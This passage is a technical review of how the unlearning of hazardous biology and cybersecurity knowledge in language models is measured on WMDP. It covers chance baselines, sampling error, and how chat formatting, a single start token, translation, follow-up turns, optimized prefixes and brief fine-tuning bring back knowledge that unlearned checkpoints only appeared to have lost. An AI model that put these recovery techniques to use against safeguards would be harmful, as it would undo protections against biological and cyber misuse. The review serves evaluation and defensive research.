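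TRU, the method from *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, did badly in an outside rerun. In its own paper, TRU scored 7.13 for readability on retained material, about the same as RMU. In the NSRU paper, TRU lowered MMLU from 57.7% to 28.0% after biology unlearning and to 35.9% after cybersecurity unlearning. But RMU also collapsed in that experiment, despite its good record elsewhere, so the rerun justifies testing TRU again but not yet rejecting it.

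## The same models scored with other question formats

Rerunning an unlearning method requires new training, but researchers can test an existing unlearned model by changing only the prompt or how they read an answer from the model's output. If the model then answers correctly far more often than guessing would explain, its weights still contain the knowledge and the standard forget score failed to detect it. Scoring at chance doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because a model at chance in ten formats may do better in an eleventh, and a model that can no longer write will fail most formats regardless of what knowledge remains in its weights.

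The right baseline for measuring a rise also depends on the question format and scoring rule. Chance is above 25% in some formats, and some scoring rules put the baseline below 25% because they count a missing answer as wrong.

### TAR and the chat format

A chat model's prompt normally contains markers that show where each speaker's turn begins, but the standard WMDP prompt omits them. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, added the markers and tested two biology checkpoints that TAR's developers had released, both made from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

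Under the standard prompt, the first checkpoint scored 24.0%, the same as the published figure. In the chat format, most of its replies were sentences that didn't start with an answer letter, so Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o and human labellers identify the chosen option from the full reply. A reply that settled on no option counted as wrong. Accuracy was above 45% whether GPT-4o or the human labellers read the replies. The checkpoint's margin over chance was therefore more than 40% of the base model's margin under the standard prompt, so TAR had hidden a good deal of knowledge without removing it.

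Much smaller changes also affected the score. The table gives letter scores on WMDP-Bio with and without the chat format, and with and without a start marker, a single token that normally opens every prompt.

| Prompt | Base model | First TAR checkpoint | Second TAR checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.1% | 24.0% | 28.1% |
| Standard with start marker | 73.2% | 39.8% | 24.3% |
| Chat format | 56.5% | 30.0% | 25.1% |
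| Chat format with start marker | 50.2% | 35.4% | 25.1% |

One extra token raised the first checkpoint's score by almost 16 points. The chat format lowered the base model's score by 15 to 23 points, even though that model had not undergone unlearning, because letter scoring uses only the first token of the reply and a chat model often starts with a word. If an unlearned model is tested in the chat format with letter scoring but the base model is not, part of this drop will look like forgetting.

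TAR's developers released the second checkpoint after finding that their retain set contained many biology passages, which had trained the model to retain some of the knowledge it was supposed to lose. After they removed those passages, the gap between formats disappeared. The second checkpoint scored near chance with all four prompts, and also when GPT-4o or people graded its written answers.

The repair also made the model worse at answering harmless biology questions. Qi and colleagues collected 100 of these, some as basic as what microbiology is, and used GPT-2, an older language model, to measure the perplexity of each model's replies, which is higher when text is less predictable. Perplexity was 3.8 for the base model and 5.0 for the first checkpoint, but 16.4 for the second, and many of the second checkpoint's replies were nonsense. So neither checkpoint really forgets the hazardous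 knowledge while still responding normally to ordinary biology questions.

Both checkpoints also did badly on tests far removed from biology. On GSM8K, the school maths test, the base model scored 74.4%, the first checkpoint 1.5% and the second 4.8%. Poor retraining by another group might explain such damage in the two large comparisons, but it can't here, because these are the developers' own models. In a general safety test, the base model complied with 22% of the harmful requests, the first checkpoint with 58% and the second with 32%.

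Utility scores also depended on the prompt. The second checkpoint scored 5.3 on MT-Bench with the start marker and 2.3 without it, but on a set of hard reasoning tasks it scored 0.2% with the marker and 24.9% without it. The base model's scores barely changed on either test. Qi and colleagues reported the better result for each test, which favors TAR because a user would have to pick one prompt.

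### The likeliest letter and the likeliest answer

A four-choice question can be scored in more than one way without any written reply. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* defines two:

letter choice = the letter ℓ with the highest p(ℓ | question and options)

text choice = the answer a with the highest (1/|a|) × log p(a | question)

The first is ordinary letter scoring. The second leaves the options out of the prompt and computes how likely the model is to write each answer in full, averaged over the answer's tokens so that long answers aren't penalized for their length.

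The invented question about plants shows how the formats can disagree. Suppose unlearning has changed the model's preferences among answer letters but barely changed the sentences it would write. Each answer has two tokens, and the model gives "The" a probability of 0.6 every time.

| Option | Probability of the letter | Probability of the second word | Average log probability of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
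| A. The flower | 0.30 | 0.02 | −2.21 |
| B. The root | 0.20 | 0.20 | −1.06 |
| C. The leaf | 0.25 | 0.10 | −1.41 |
| D. The seed | 0.15 | 0.05 | −1.75 |

Letter scoring records A, which is wrong, while text scoring records B, the correct answer. If this happened across a whole benchmark, the model would have a low forget score even though it could still explain how plants take in water.

Text scoring also has faults, because averaging log-probabilities over tokens favours long phrases that are easy to finish once begun. Suppose the right answer is a rare one-token name with a probability of 0.05, and a wrong answer has four tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. The model is about seven times as likely to write the right answer, but the wrong one scores higher, with an average of −1.23 against −3.00. Questions about which of several statements is false also make little sense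 without the options. A gap between the two scores shows that the format matters, but not which score is more accurate.

The choice of format can even change which method looks better. For the first 100 questions in each part of WMDP, the same paper searched for the shortest string that, when added to the prompt, would make Zephyr-7B give the right answer, and counted a success if the string was short enough. Both RMU and NPO reduced the success rate slightly when the right letter only had to score higher than the other three, and a lot when it had to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU reduced the rate on Bio and Cyber, while NPO tended to raise it above the base model's. NPO can't have added knowledge of virology. More likely, the NPO model was easier to steer with an added string, and with 100 questions some of the difference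 could be noise.

A prompt found by search may also supply the answers itself. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* examines an improved version of GCG, which finds a 100-token prefix that brings back unlearned knowledge. With the prefix, an unlearned model reached 53.9% on WMDP-Bio under letter scoring but only 26.3% when it had to write its answer. The paper estimates that 100 tokens can carry about 1,500 bits, enough to specify the right letter for 55% of some 1,300 questions, which takes about 1,430 bits.

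This shows that a prefix could hold the answers, but not that it does. The original attack optimized the prefix on fewer than ten questions, so the prefix could not have picked up the answers to the rest. The paper's stronger evidence comes from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers trained a copy on the test questions until it had memorized them, optimized a prefix on that copy using seven questions, and gave the prefix to the original model, whose score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. Leaked answers may explain some of the gain, but a model this small often handles four-choice questions badly, and the prefix may simply have helped with the format. Prompts that nobody has optimized, like the chat format, don't carry this risk of leaking answers.

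### Moving the right answer

Some format changes lower the score, and these can expose a collapsed model. In March 2026, *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* reported that GradDiff's accuracy fell from 24.0% to zero when the researchers moved the right answers from position A to position D and changed nothing else. The paper reports this as "unlearning performance", which is 100% minus accuracy, so the same model appeared to improve from 76 to 100. Plain gradient ascent also reached 100.

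The paper attributes this to the models producing nearly the same gibberish for every question and always ranking A highest among the letters. Such a model is right only when the answer is A, so it gets every question wrong once no correct answer is in position A. Its knowledge has not changed, and neither the first score nor the perfect one measures it.

Before the reordering, the gradient ascent and GradDiff models had exactly the same Bio and MMLU scores as the collapsed models in the NSRU paper. If all these models always answer with a single letter, that alone would explain the match.

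A fairer test would ask each question four times, with the right answer in a different position each time. A model that always picked the same letter would then score exactly 25% and would never get a question right in all four orders. A random guesser would do that on about one question in 256, so any larger share would be good evidence of knowledge.

### Asking again

A model that always chooses the same letter may still rank the other three sensibly. Pan and Wang (2026) tested a similar idea in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B with gradient ascent and NPO, with and without protection for other text, and compared them with published RMU checkpoints. Each model chose a letter and then got a second turn.

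In one version, the user asked the model to reconsider every answer, right or wrong. The request doesn't reveal whether the answer was correct, so chance accuracy stays at 25%. In another, the user told the model when its answer was wrong, and the program prevented it from choosing the same letter again. A model guessing among the three remaining options would correct a third of its mistakes on average, for an overall accuracy of 25 + 75/3 = 50%. An overall score near 50% in that version is therefore not evidence of knowledge, and the share of mistakes corrected is easier to interpret.

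| Model | First answer on Bio | After reconsidering | Mistakes corrected with the first letter barred | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 25% | 33% | 25% |
| Llama, base | 66.9% | 65.5% | 48.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama, GradDiff | 25.7% | 48.0% | 66.8% | 26.8% |
| Llama, NPO with retain loss | 25.4% | 52.8% | 61.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama, RMU | 26.9% | 26.8% | 36.8% | 55.2% |
| Zephyr, base | 62.8% | 55.3% | 51.4% | 55.2% |
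| Zephyr, GradDiff | 25.5% | 32.7% | 59.8% | 24.7% |
| Zephyr, NPO with retain loss | 25.5% | 36.6% | 50.7% | 23.5% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 32.1% | 29.2% | 34.9% | 54.3% |

The GradDiff version of Llama scored about as well as random guessing on its first answers, then corrected two thirds of its mistakes. The base model corrected fewer, but only because it had already answered the easier questions correctly. RMU corrected barely more than a third of its mistakes on Llama, and its rate on Zephyr was within sampling error of a third. The pattern was the same but weaker in cybersecurity, where the Llama version of GradDiff corrected 52.7% of its mistakes and RMU corrected 34.6%, but merely asking GradDiff to reconsider added only three points.

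Pan and Wang suggested that asking for a correction triggers extra reasoning that bypasses the unlearning. That seems unlikely, because the program read the second answer from the probabilities of single letters and the model wrote out no reasoning. A simpler explanation is that training disrupted the model's letter preferences more in one prompt layout than in another.

The MMLU column shows that the NPO and GradDiff models were also close to chance on general knowledge, so this experiment is limited evidence about the methods themselves. The models had collapsed on four-choice questions of every kind, and the second turn may have reversed that general damage along with the forgetting. The experiment shows that the collapse was easy to reverse, but not how much knowledge could be recovered from a well-tuned NPO model. Higher learning rates made the knowledge harder to recover, but the models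 then also stopped changing their answers when the user corrected them.

Pan and Wang found a smaller effect when they placed five questions, with feedback on each answer, before the one they scored. On Llama, this raised the Bio scores of GradDiff and NPO by about four to seven points, even when the five questions were about sociology. Five solved examples raised scores somewhat more. The largest gain was 13 points, for NPO with a retain loss on Zephyr. Sociology questions contain no virology, so the gain probably comes largely from helping a damaged model handle the four-choice format.

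With RMU, the effect went in the opposite direction. After five sociology questions, its MMLU accuracy was 60.9% on Llama and 55.4% on Zephyr. After five questions from WMDP-Bio, it was 23.0% and 25.3%. A user who had mentioned a dangerous virus earlier in the conversation would get near-random answers about history or law. A language model computes the activations for each token partly from those for earlier tokens, so RMU's scrambling of the hazardous text probably spreads to whatever follows. A standard MMLU run doesn't measure this drop in accuracy because it asks each question in a fresh prompt.

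### Rewording and translation

Doshi and Stickland (2024) had reworded the questions earlier, in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*. They applied RMU and LLMU to the same two base models and tried around 40 variants of each question. Some variants added filler text or put five solved examples from unrelated MMLU subjects before the question. Others turned the question into a conversation or a poem, replaced technical terms, or translated it into one of eleven languages. They left out LLMU's random answers, so the method was in effect gradient ascent with a KL penalty.

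They reported relative increases in accuracy of up to 1,750%, from baselines well below chance. The baselines were this low because they counted missing answers as wrong and chose checkpoints that scored below 20%. The table shows results for the standard prompt and the most successful variant for each model. The last column includes only questions that the model answered.

| Part and model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when the model answered |
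|---|---|---|
| Bio, Zephyr with LLMU | 18.5% → 25.4% | 68.9% → 33.3% |
| Bio, Zephyr with RMU | 14.6% → 29.3% | 39.1% → 32.1% |
| Bio, Llama with LLMU | 3.0% → 37.4% | 59.4% → 48.6% |
| Bio, Llama with RMU | 10.8% → 21.3% | 29.6% → 30.4% |
| Cyber, Llama with LLMU | 1.0% → 17.8% | 51.4% → 46.8% |

The 1,750% figure comes from the last row, where accuracy rose from 1.0% to 17.8%, still below chance. Dividing the first column by the second shows that the share of questions the model answered rose from about 2% to 38%. Translation into Farsi made it answer more often but no more accurately. The better evidence is Llama with LLMU on Bio, which got 37.4% of all questions right in Hindi even though missing answers were scored as wrong. RMU's accuracy on the Bio questions it answered stayed between 30% and 39%, compared with 66% and 71% for the base models, and rewording never raised it by more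 than a percentage point.

Translation can also restore fluent text without restoring facts. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* prints replies from Zephyr models trained with NPO, RMU and a weighted form of gradient ascent. The replies to biology questions were meaningless characters or repeated fragments in English, but readable text in Spanish. The paper treats this as recovered knowledge, but the printed Spanish examples don't answer the questions. One ends up describing an invented patient's surgery, and another discusses mental health law in New York. The examples do show that the effect of unlearning depends heavily on English vocabulary, as one would expect if the models had learned to detect the subject's words.

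TRU, that paper's own method, held up better. It refuses with a written explanation, and an AI judge graded its replies to hazardous biology questions 7.0 out of 10 for withholding the content, refusing clearly and offering an alternative. Translation into Spanish or Russian and two common jailbreak prompts each lowered the grade by less than 0.7. Consistent refusals are useful to a developer but are weak evidence about whether the hazardous knowledge remains in the weights.

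### Which families move most

Scores changed most in these tests for methods that train on outputs. Models unlearned with GradDiff, NPO and LLMU all revealed knowledge when given a second question, solved examples or a translation. Many of those models had also lost most of their general ability, while the RMU checkpoints in the multi-turn study came from groups that had tuned them, so some of the difference comes from the quality of the training runs. TAR's scores changed a lot in one checkpoint and hardly at all in another, which suggests that the retain text mattered more than the method. None of the five studies tested ELM, RR or UNDO, although ELM gave the right fact in 38% of its written answers in Fan and colleagues' comparison.

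RMU's scores changed least across question formats, which is expected because RMU gives hazardous text almost the same activation regardless of wording. This stability is therefore not evidence that the knowledge in the upper layers, which RMU doesn't change, is gone.

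## How far the questions can be guessed, and how well the forget text covers them

Papers on unlearning usually treat 25% as the score of a model that lacks the hazardous knowledge. That is right only if such a model can do no better than guess at random. A working model can use clues in the wording of the options, so its score without the tested knowledge, or no-knowledge accuracy, may be well above 25%. *Position* (2026) argues for judging unlearning against a model trained without the forget data, or the best available approximation. By that standard, unlearning shouldn't suppress abilities the reference model has, including the ability to guess well on a multiple-choice test.

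### Biology answers without the questions

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. They also gave three open models the four options without the question. Llama 3.3 70B chose the right one 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Memorized test questions probably don't explain these scores, because Llama 3.3 did best and its training data reportedly ends three months before WMDP's release.

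All three models got the same 405 questions right, or 32% of the set. If they had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on about 20. One of the 405 is about what an influenza enzyme does when the virus replicates. The correct answer is the longest option and the only one in which the enzyme copies the virus's RNA.

O'Brien and colleagues dropped these 405 questions to make a harder subset of 868, which still contains some clues. Subtracting 405 from each model's correct answers leaves Llama 3.3 with about 34% on the harder subset, and the other two with 29% and 27%. A different model might guess better, since the 405 were chosen for being easy for these three.

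They also made a fill-in-the-blank version, which hides the options and uses the text scoring described earlier. They used OpenAI's o3 to find and remove 197 questions that don't work without visible options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer, which left 1,076. This version is much harder even for models with the relevant knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.4% on the full multiple-choice set, 64.6% on the harder subset and 46.3% on the fill-in-the-blank version.

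Shuffling the options is a weaker remedy. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options. Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, answered 560 of the 1,273 Bio questions correctly in the standard test but only 172 in every order. This removes lucky guesses but not clues in the options themselves, because the longest option is still the longest in any order.

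A model that knows virology can sometimes answer correctly without seeing the question, by recognizing the one true statement among the four choices rather than by using a test-taking trick. The three large models' scores without the question therefore don't measure how well a model lacking that knowledge would do.

### Models that never saw the text

O'Brien and colleagues paid for an approximation of the reference model that WMDP lacks, under a computing contract worth $476,000. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One saw everything, and the others saw data from which a filter had removed text related to hazardous biology:

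1. Llama 3.3 70B extracted technical terms from WMDP's biology forget papers, which produced a blocklist of 6,178 terms.
2. The filter flagged every document containing at least two of these terms.
3. The "strong" filter dropped all flagged documents, about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the data for a final phase of 50 billion tokens.
4. The "weak" filter did the same in the main phase. In the final phase, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and let some back in, so only 5% were dropped.

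Two more models used the classifier in the main phase. All the filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one.

| Model (main phase / final phase) | All 1,273 | 405 guessable | 868 harder | Fill-in-the-blank | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter (blocklist / blocklist) | 39.9% | 49.1% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter (blocklist / classifier) | 41.2% | 56.8% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
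| Classifier / classifier | – | – | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Classifier / blocklist | – | – | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% |

(The paper's own tables differ by up to 0.7 points on some scores for the harder subset.)

The filtered models scored about 40% on the full benchmark, although they had seen very little of the relevant text. They scored at chance on the fill-in-the-blank version, so most of their 15-point margin over chance on the full benchmark probably comes from the answer options. Unfamiliarity with the test format doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, both gained about two points on the harder subset and the gap between them stayed the same.

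Knowledge helps on the guessable questions too. Filtering lowered the models' scores by 17 to 24 points on these questions, compared with 6 to 9 on the harder subset. Dropping the 405 questions removes many clues, but it also removes the questions on which missing knowledge lowers scores the most.

I treat 40% as a rough estimate of no-knowledge accuracy on WMDP-Bio, since the filtered models are imperfect references. Some hazardous text must have got through, which would raise their scores, though the blocklist caught 98% of the hazard-related documents in a labelled test. The filter also removed a lot of harmless biology. In the version of that test that included web pages, only 44% of flagged documents were hazard-related. The filtered models are also weak, scoring around 44% on MMLU against 58% for Zephyr-7B. A stronger model might make better use of clues in the questions and score higher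 without knowing any more virology.

### How ignorance differs from unlearning

O'Brien and colleagues also applied representation rerouting (RR), which they call circuit breaking, to the unfiltered model, both alone and with latent adversarial training. The RR models scored slightly lower than the filtered ones on the harder multiple-choice questions but slightly higher on the fill-in-the-blank version. The fill-in-the-blank scores suggest that the RR models retained more knowledge than the filtered models, which were never trained on the text, although the multiple-choice scores suggest the opposite.

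The RMU and ELM scores of roughly 25% to 32% in earlier comparisons are far below the 46% that comes from always picking the longest option. An unlearned model can score this low if it no longer uses the options sensibly. Farrell and colleagues found that gemma-2b-it chose A on 62% of Bio questions after RMU, compared with 25% before, so it can't have been making much use of the wording.

The two kinds of model also behave differently when the prompt contains the information they need. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of forget papers, then tested the models with the relevant abstract in the prompt. The unfiltered models and those that had only been filtered did well. Filtered models that had also gone through RR were less likely to answer correctly. This helps against an attacker with a search tool, but it also means the models read less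 well in one subject, which missing knowledge alone doesn't cause.

The filtered models and RR differed most clearly under fine-tuning. The filtered models' hazardous knowledge stayed low through up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of WMDP's forget text. RR's protection wore off quickly even when the fine-tuning text was Wikitext, which isn't about biology. Wikitext can hardly have taught the model virology, so the knowledge must still have been in its weights.

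Scores can also rise after fine-tuning without the model recovering knowledge. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues mixed deliberately false biology papers into the final training phase of a filtered model, hoping to make it more resistant. On most tests, its scores were more likely to rise than fall. They suspected that training on text about biology had made the model better at exploiting clues, which is plausible because false papers shouldn't teach correct facts. An attack on the filtered models' activations also raised their multiple-choice scores but not their fill-in-the-blank scores.

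### Guessing on the cybersecurity questions

There is much less evidence on Cyber, and it comes from Sondej and Yang (2025), *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. Before computing each weight update, their method, CIR, removes directions common to many texts from the activations and gradients, so that training mostly changes what is specific to the forget text. They noticed that fine-tuning attacks restored a good deal of accuracy on Cyber and looked at which questions accounted for the recovery.

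The correct option was the longest in 11 of the 21 questions on which accuracy rose (52%) and in one of the other seven (14%). One more such question among the seven would have doubled the second percentage. If length had nothing to do with recovery, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still appear about 9% of the time.

Sondej and Yang also found the pattern by searching for one. They showed Claude Opus 4.1 the results for each question, and it suggested that the right answers were often the most detailed. They then checked answer length on the same questions, so the finding justifies a proper audit of Cyber but little more.

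One of their example questions asks what the "-max_len" flag does in LibFuzzer, a tool for testing software. In all four options, the flag sets a maximum of some kind, but only the correct one mentions length, so a model could answer correctly even if it had forgotten everything about LibFuzzer.

### What the forget text covers

Clues in the questions can keep a model's score high even after it has lost the relevant knowledge. The score can also stay high if the forget text doesn't cover some of the questions, because a method may remove everything in that text without removing the knowledge needed to answer them.

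Hu and colleagues checked how well the forget text covers the questions while testing SHRED, their self-distillation method. They searched the forget text for any word of at least seven characters from each correct answer, excluding common words, and did the same with words from the questions.

| Part | Questions | Forget documents | Questions with an answer word in the text | Questions with a question word in the text |
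|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio | 1,273 | 24,453 | 92.9% | 100.0% |
| Cyber | 1,987 | 1,000 | 46.1% | 99.9% |

The matches in the last column can be coincidences, because a document can share a word with an answer without teaching it. Hu and colleagues read five of the Cyber answer matches and judged four to be coincidences, while the fifth document taught something close to the answer. In one coincidence, an answer about special characters in passwords matched the word "specially" in a document about memory on Android phones. In another, the question was about the return address that a program stores in memory, and the matching document was about the hardware addresses of network cards.

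They estimated from this that the forget text covers 10% to 15% of the Cyber questions. But one fifth of 46% is about 9%, and five examples are too few for a precise figure. The 95% interval for one success in five runs from under 1% to about 72%, so coverage could be anywhere from almost none to a third of those questions.

Hu and colleagues call 46.1% an upper bound, but their rule can also miss real coverage. An answer of only short words, numbers or code has no keyword to match, even if the text explains it well. The Bio figure may be inflated, since a collection with 24 times as many documents will produce more accidental matches. Hu and colleagues report no similar reading of the Bio matches.

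The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but Bio almost certainly has the better coverage, because its forget set includes papers that the question writers used.

Some researchers avoid the problem by writing new forget text from the questions. Sondej and Yang started with a version of WMDP that others had filtered to remove duplicates and questions that test skills. They kept only questions with answers shorter than 60 characters, which left 189 Bio and 298 Cyber questions, about 15% of each part. They had GPT-4.1 write simple sentences stating each tested fact, and trained on three sentences per question. *RepSelect* (2026) uses subsets of the same size and also trains on three paraphrases per question. It measures the per-token probability that the model assigns to the correct answer instead of letter accuracy.

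The forget text in these experiments covers every question by design. The experiments are good tests of whether a method can remove particular facts, but they don't show whether forgetting spreads to facts outside that text. Their scores aren't comparable with ordinary forget scores.

### Why Bio and Cyber reward different methods

SHRED lowered Zephyr-7B's Cyber score by only about three to five points. Higher learning rates lowered it further, but only with a severe drop in MMLU. Hu and colleagues attribute the weak result to the forget text's poor coverage of the questions. They had an interest in an explanation that doesn't fault SHRED, but when Tang and Khanna reran UNDIAL, a closely related method, Zephyr also kept more than half of its above-chance Cyber score.

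RMU trains on the same kind of text and lowers the score from 44% to 28%. If the text covers only a minority of the questions, much of that drop must come from questions the text doesn't answer. RMU seems to disrupt the model's handling of the whole subject, wherever the model learned it.

The method from Turani and colleagues is an even clearer case. It redirects activations while the model runs and never changes the weights, so every fact the model knew is still stored in them. It lowered Zephyr-7B's Cyber score from 43.1% to 26.5%, while MMLU fell by less than a point. It used the forget text only to identify which activations to redirect.

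Whether this breadth is good depends on what the developer wants. Li and colleagues designed WMDP to reward forgetting that generalizes, and a company trying to block help with hacking wouldn't want protection that covers only the contents of 1,000 documents. But a method that makes a model forget hazardous facts outside the forget text can make it forget harmless ones too. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) tested models on harmless questions very close to the hazardous material and found severe damage that did not show up on MMLU, even in the subjects nearest the target.

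A method that removes exactly what its training text contains could therefore do well on Bio and appear to fail on Cyber, while one that disrupts the whole field would do well on both. Some papers average the two scores, which hides this difference and favours the broader method.

Cyber scores are even harder to interpret, because nobody has pretrained a model without the cybersecurity text to see what it would score. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a version of Zephyr-7B with no hacking knowledge would get 35% by reading code and using clues. Then only nine points of the real model's 44% would depend on hazardous knowledge, and a method that lowered the score to 28% would have removed some harmless ability as well.

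## How to read a forget score near 25%

*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) gives the usual interpretation that accuracy close to 0.25 indicates successful unlearning. But the score is an average over a limited number of questions, and models in very different states can score close to 0.25.

### Sampling error

Letter scoring involves no random choices, so scoring the same model twice gives the same result. The uncertainty comes from the questions. WMDP's writers could have written another 1,273 biology questions on the same topics, and any model would have scored slightly differently on them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary set, and gives formulas for how far a score may be from the model's accuracy on that larger set. For accuracy a on n questions:

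standard error = √(a × (1 − a) / n)

The 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either way. To compare two models, combine their standard errors:

standard error of the gap = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

At 25% accuracy, in percentage points, this gives:

| Questions | Standard error | 95% range | Gap needed between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio (1,273) | 1.2 | ±2.4 | 3.4 |
| WMDP-Cyber (1,987) | 1.0 | ±1.9 | 2.7 |
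| A sample of 500 | 1.9 | ±3.8 | 5.4 |

In Che and colleagues' comparison, the best checkpoints scored 24% on Bio for ELM, 25% for GradDiff, and 26% for RMU and RR. The four methods are tied on this measure because the largest gap is two points, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

Even a threshold of 3.4 points is too low when a table compares many methods. If eight models all guessed at random on Bio, the highest and lowest scores would typically be about 3.5 points apart. Eight methods make 28 pairs, and a simple correction for that many comparisons raises the required gap to about 5.4 points. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such tests, applied a correction to a public comparison of language models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

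These formulas treat the two models as if they had answered different questions. A paired test uses the fact that they answered the same ones:

standard error of the gap = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' per-question results. If r is 0.5, the gap needed for significance on Bio falls from 3.4 to 2.4 points. The paired test depends almost entirely on the questions that only one model gets right, because the rest don't help show which model is better.

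Suppose one model answers 331 Bio questions correctly (26%) and another answers 306 (24%). The result of a paired test depends on how many correct answers they share:

| Both right | Only the first right | Only the second right | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 251 | 226 | 1.1 |
| 231 | 100 | 75 | 1.9 |
| 281 | 50 | 25 | 2.9 |

Only the last row passes the usual threshold of 1.96. The first row is what two independent guessers would produce, and pairing doesn't help in that case. If one model always answers A and the other always answers B, they never get the same question right, so the correlation is negative and the gap needed rises to about 3.9 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) therefore points out that a single error bar per model can't in general settle every comparison on a leaderboard. A paired test needs each model's answers to individual questions,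 which the papers' tables don't give. Anyone could collect them from released models, such as the 64 from Che and colleagues.

Miller also recommends scoring probabilities where possible. On WMDP, this would mean rescaling the four letters' probabilities to add up to 1 and averaging the correct letter's probability across questions. Suppose an unlearned model's letter probabilities are almost flat, and the correct letter averages 0.26 with a standard deviation of 0.05 across questions. The standard error is only 0.14 percentage points, so the extra point above chance is clearly real. Ordinary letter scoring could easily miss it because it keeps only the top letter.

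### From a score to a share of questions known

Let k be the share of questions a model knows, and suppose it always answers those correctly. On the rest, its accuracy is the no-knowledge accuracy g. Its total accuracy is:

a = k + (1 − k) × g

Solving for k gives:

k = (a − g) / (1 − g)

If a model scores 31% and g is 25%, then k = 6/75 = 8%. If g is 31%, the same score gives k = 0. The choice of g matters even more for Bio, where models pretrained without the hazardous text scored about 40%:

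| Accuracy | k if g = 25% | k if g = 31% | k if g = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | −9% | −25% |
| 31% | 8% | 0% | −15% |
| 40% | 20% | 13% | 0% |
| 63.7% (Zephyr-7B before unlearning) | 52% | 47% | 40% |

A negative k means the model scores lower than a working model without the knowledge would, so missing knowledge alone can't explain its score. In that case, k can't be read as a share.

The estimated share of questions a model still knows (k) depends more on the assumed accuracy of its guesses (g) than on sampling error. For a score of 31% on Bio, setting g to 25% gives a k of 8%, plus or minus 3.4 points of sampling error. Raising g to 40% changes k by 23 points. The usual figure for the share of above-chance accuracy removed also depends on g. RMU lowers Zephyr-7B's score from 63.7% to 31.2%, which removes 84% of the above-chance margin if g is 25%, but 137% if g is 40%.

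*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) applies the same correction to utility, with g set to 25%, and multiplies the result by a chance-corrected measure of unlearning. A model that has fallen to chance on the utility test therefore gets a total of zero, however low its forget score. This is a sensible way to penalize collapse, but the formula replaces negative corrected utility with zero, so a model well below chance on the utility test gets the same total as one at chance.

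The formula for k also assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. A model that can rule out one wrong option on every question, but knows nothing more, scores 33% and gets k = 11%. And k measures only the knowledge a model uses under one particular prompt, so a model that knows every answer but expresses none of them can have k = 0.

### Four models that score 25%

| Model | Check | Result that identifies it |
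|---|---|---|
| Lacks the knowledge but works normally | Ask for written answers to hazardous and ordinary questions in several formats | Fluent replies without the hazardous facts, and normal answers elsewhere |
| Always picks the same letter | Count the letters it picks, then move the correct answers | One letter nearly every time, and a score that follows that letter |
| Can no longer write | Read its replies, and test conversation and written maths | Gibberish or repetition |
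| Holds the knowledge but doesn't express it | Change the prompt, examine the activations, or train briefly on unrelated text | Correct answers well above the no-knowledge rate |

Developers want the first model, but it is the hardest to confirm because the only evidence for it is that attempts to find something else have failed. On Bio, the fill-in-the-blank version is the fairer test because a model without the knowledge would score close to 25% on it.

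Counting how often a model picks each letter is an easy check. A random guesser would pick each letter about 318 times on Bio, give or take 30. If a model picks C 1,200 times, its score mostly measures how often C is correct. Rotating the answer options is a stronger test. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) counts a question as known only if the model answers it correctly in every rotation.

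Answering a question correctly in all 24 orders of its options doesn't rule out that the model is using clues in the options. Farrell and colleagues found that Gemma-2b-it answered 172 Bio questions correctly in every order, and that it still got 39 of them right in every order when the prompt left out the question. They also found that the model tended to choose options like "All of the above", which are usually correct in WMDP-Bio.

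A model that can't write is easy to identify by reading its replies. Researchers who have only the scoring program can add up the probabilities of the four letters after "Answer:". If the total falls from 0.70 in the base model to 0.01 after unlearning, the unlearned model would almost always write something other than one of those letters. That could be a refusal or nonsense, so someone still has to read the text to tell which.

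Adding an "I don't know" option doesn't solve this. *Leak@k* (2025) added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option to the WMDP-Bio questions and compared the probabilities of the options' text. The base model chose the new option 12.4% of the time, the RMU model 62.5% and the NPO model 94.2%. NPO may have made the technical words in the other four options improbable, which left the ordinary sentence as the most probable option. This is more likely than the model having learned to admit ignorance, because the model often produced gibberish when it wrote freely.

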